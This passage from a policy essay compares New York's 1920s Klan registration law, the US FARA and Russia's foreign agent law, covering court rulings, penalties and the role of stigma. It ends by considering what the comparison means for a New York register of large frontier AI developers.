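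The labelling rules alone had done a lot of damage before then. A 2020 order required listed media to print the notice on written material in type twice the size of the main text. A court fined the environmentalist Andrey Rudomakha 100,000 roubles (about €1,500) for publishing an obituary without a label. The authorities fined Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and its director about €16 million in 1,044 cases. In December 2021 Russian courts dissolved two organisations for repeated labelling offences. Both belonged to Memorial, which documented Soviet repression and defended human rights.

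### The rulings from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on the law in June 2022, in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*. The court found that Russia's use of the label against non-governmental organisations violated freedom of association, read in the light of freedom of expression (Krupskiy 2025, *Kobaliya and others v. Russia*).

In *Kobaliya*, decided in October 2024, the court again ruled against Russia, this time over the later, harsher versions of the law. It found that the label misled the public, because the ministry could call someone an agent without evidence that they acted for anybody. It also found that officials had no good reason to publish listed people's personal data or to bar them from teaching. The court's summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), concludes that the law's purpose was to punish and intimidate rather than to meet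 a real need for transparency or security.

The judgment had no effect in Russia, which had left the European human rights system in September 2022. The Record reports that Russian authorities do not carry out rulings that became final after 15 March of that year. Other governments have adopted similar laws, and ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights* names Georgia and Turkey among those using them to try to silence critics.

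### What might explain the different outcomes

Four conditions differ between the three laws.

| | Klan law | FARA | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that someone is covered | The society, then prosecutors and a court | The agent, then prosecutors and a court | The Ministry of Justice |
| Whether courts can stop it | Yes, but they upheld it | Yes, and they have limited it | Not in practice |
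| Political power of those listed | Weak in New York, strong in some other states | Often strong | Weak |
| Stigma of the label | The Klan was already notorious | Mild for lobbyists, worse for activists | Severe |
| Later penalties | None apparent | Few | Many |

Under FARA, the Justice Department has to go to court if an alleged agent refuses to register. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the department in the civil case *Attorney General v. Wynn*, holding that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the principal. In Russia, the Justice Ministry adds people to its register of foreign agents without going to court, and they have to sue to be removed.

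Independent courts seem to matter more than the other conditions. An American judge acquitted Du Bois, and the Supreme Court struck down the 1950 bans on passports and defence jobs. Russian courts helped the government enforce its law. But a government that controls its courts can punish its critics without a register, so the register may have been a convenient tool rather than the cause of the repression. Even so, it made repression easier, as the 2022 law shows.

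Political power may explain why FARA's register shrank. Lobbying firms, law firms and their clients are well placed to win exemptions. Activists usually have less influence. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026) reports that a House committee held a hearing in early 2026 on foreign influence in American non-profits. The evidence from the Klan is mixed. By 1930 it claimed 11 governors and 16 senators as members, but New York's governor in 1923 was Al Smith, a Catholic whom it detested. According to *The Supreme Court, Education, and the KKK in the 1920s*, the justices of the period were also hostile to the Klan.

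The effect of stigma is harder to isolate because the law itself can create stigma. In a 2023 Russian survey quoted in *Kobaliya*, 61% of respondents defined foreign agents as traitors who spread lies for money from unfriendly states. The share who spontaneously associated the term with a traitor had risen from 7% to 18% in a year. If a media outlet they followed received the label, 38% said they would use it less or stop using it. A group with this reputation has few defenders when the government proposes another restriction, and each restriction makes the group look more dangerous.

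Three cases cannot establish a rule. All four conditions were unfavourable in Russia, so nobody can tell from its history which of them mattered most. The Klan never gave New York a list to build on, which may be the only reason no further penalties followed. All three laws are also politically charged, whereas registers of charities, dentists and lobbyists rarely attract attention. Finding out how often registers gain disabilities would require a broad sample that included such routine registers. FARA's history at least disproves the strongest version of the claim, since its register has lasted 88 years without acquiring anything like the 1950 disabilities.

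For AI developers in New York, all four conditions currently look more like those under FARA than those in Russia. A developer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and an independent court can settle a dispute. The largest developers have money, lobbyists and access to the White House, although the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic shows that a rich company can still fall out of favour. "Large frontier developer" is a neutral label for now, but public opinion could quickly change that after a serious accident. Legislators who wanted to bar the companies from state contracts would already have a list of their names.
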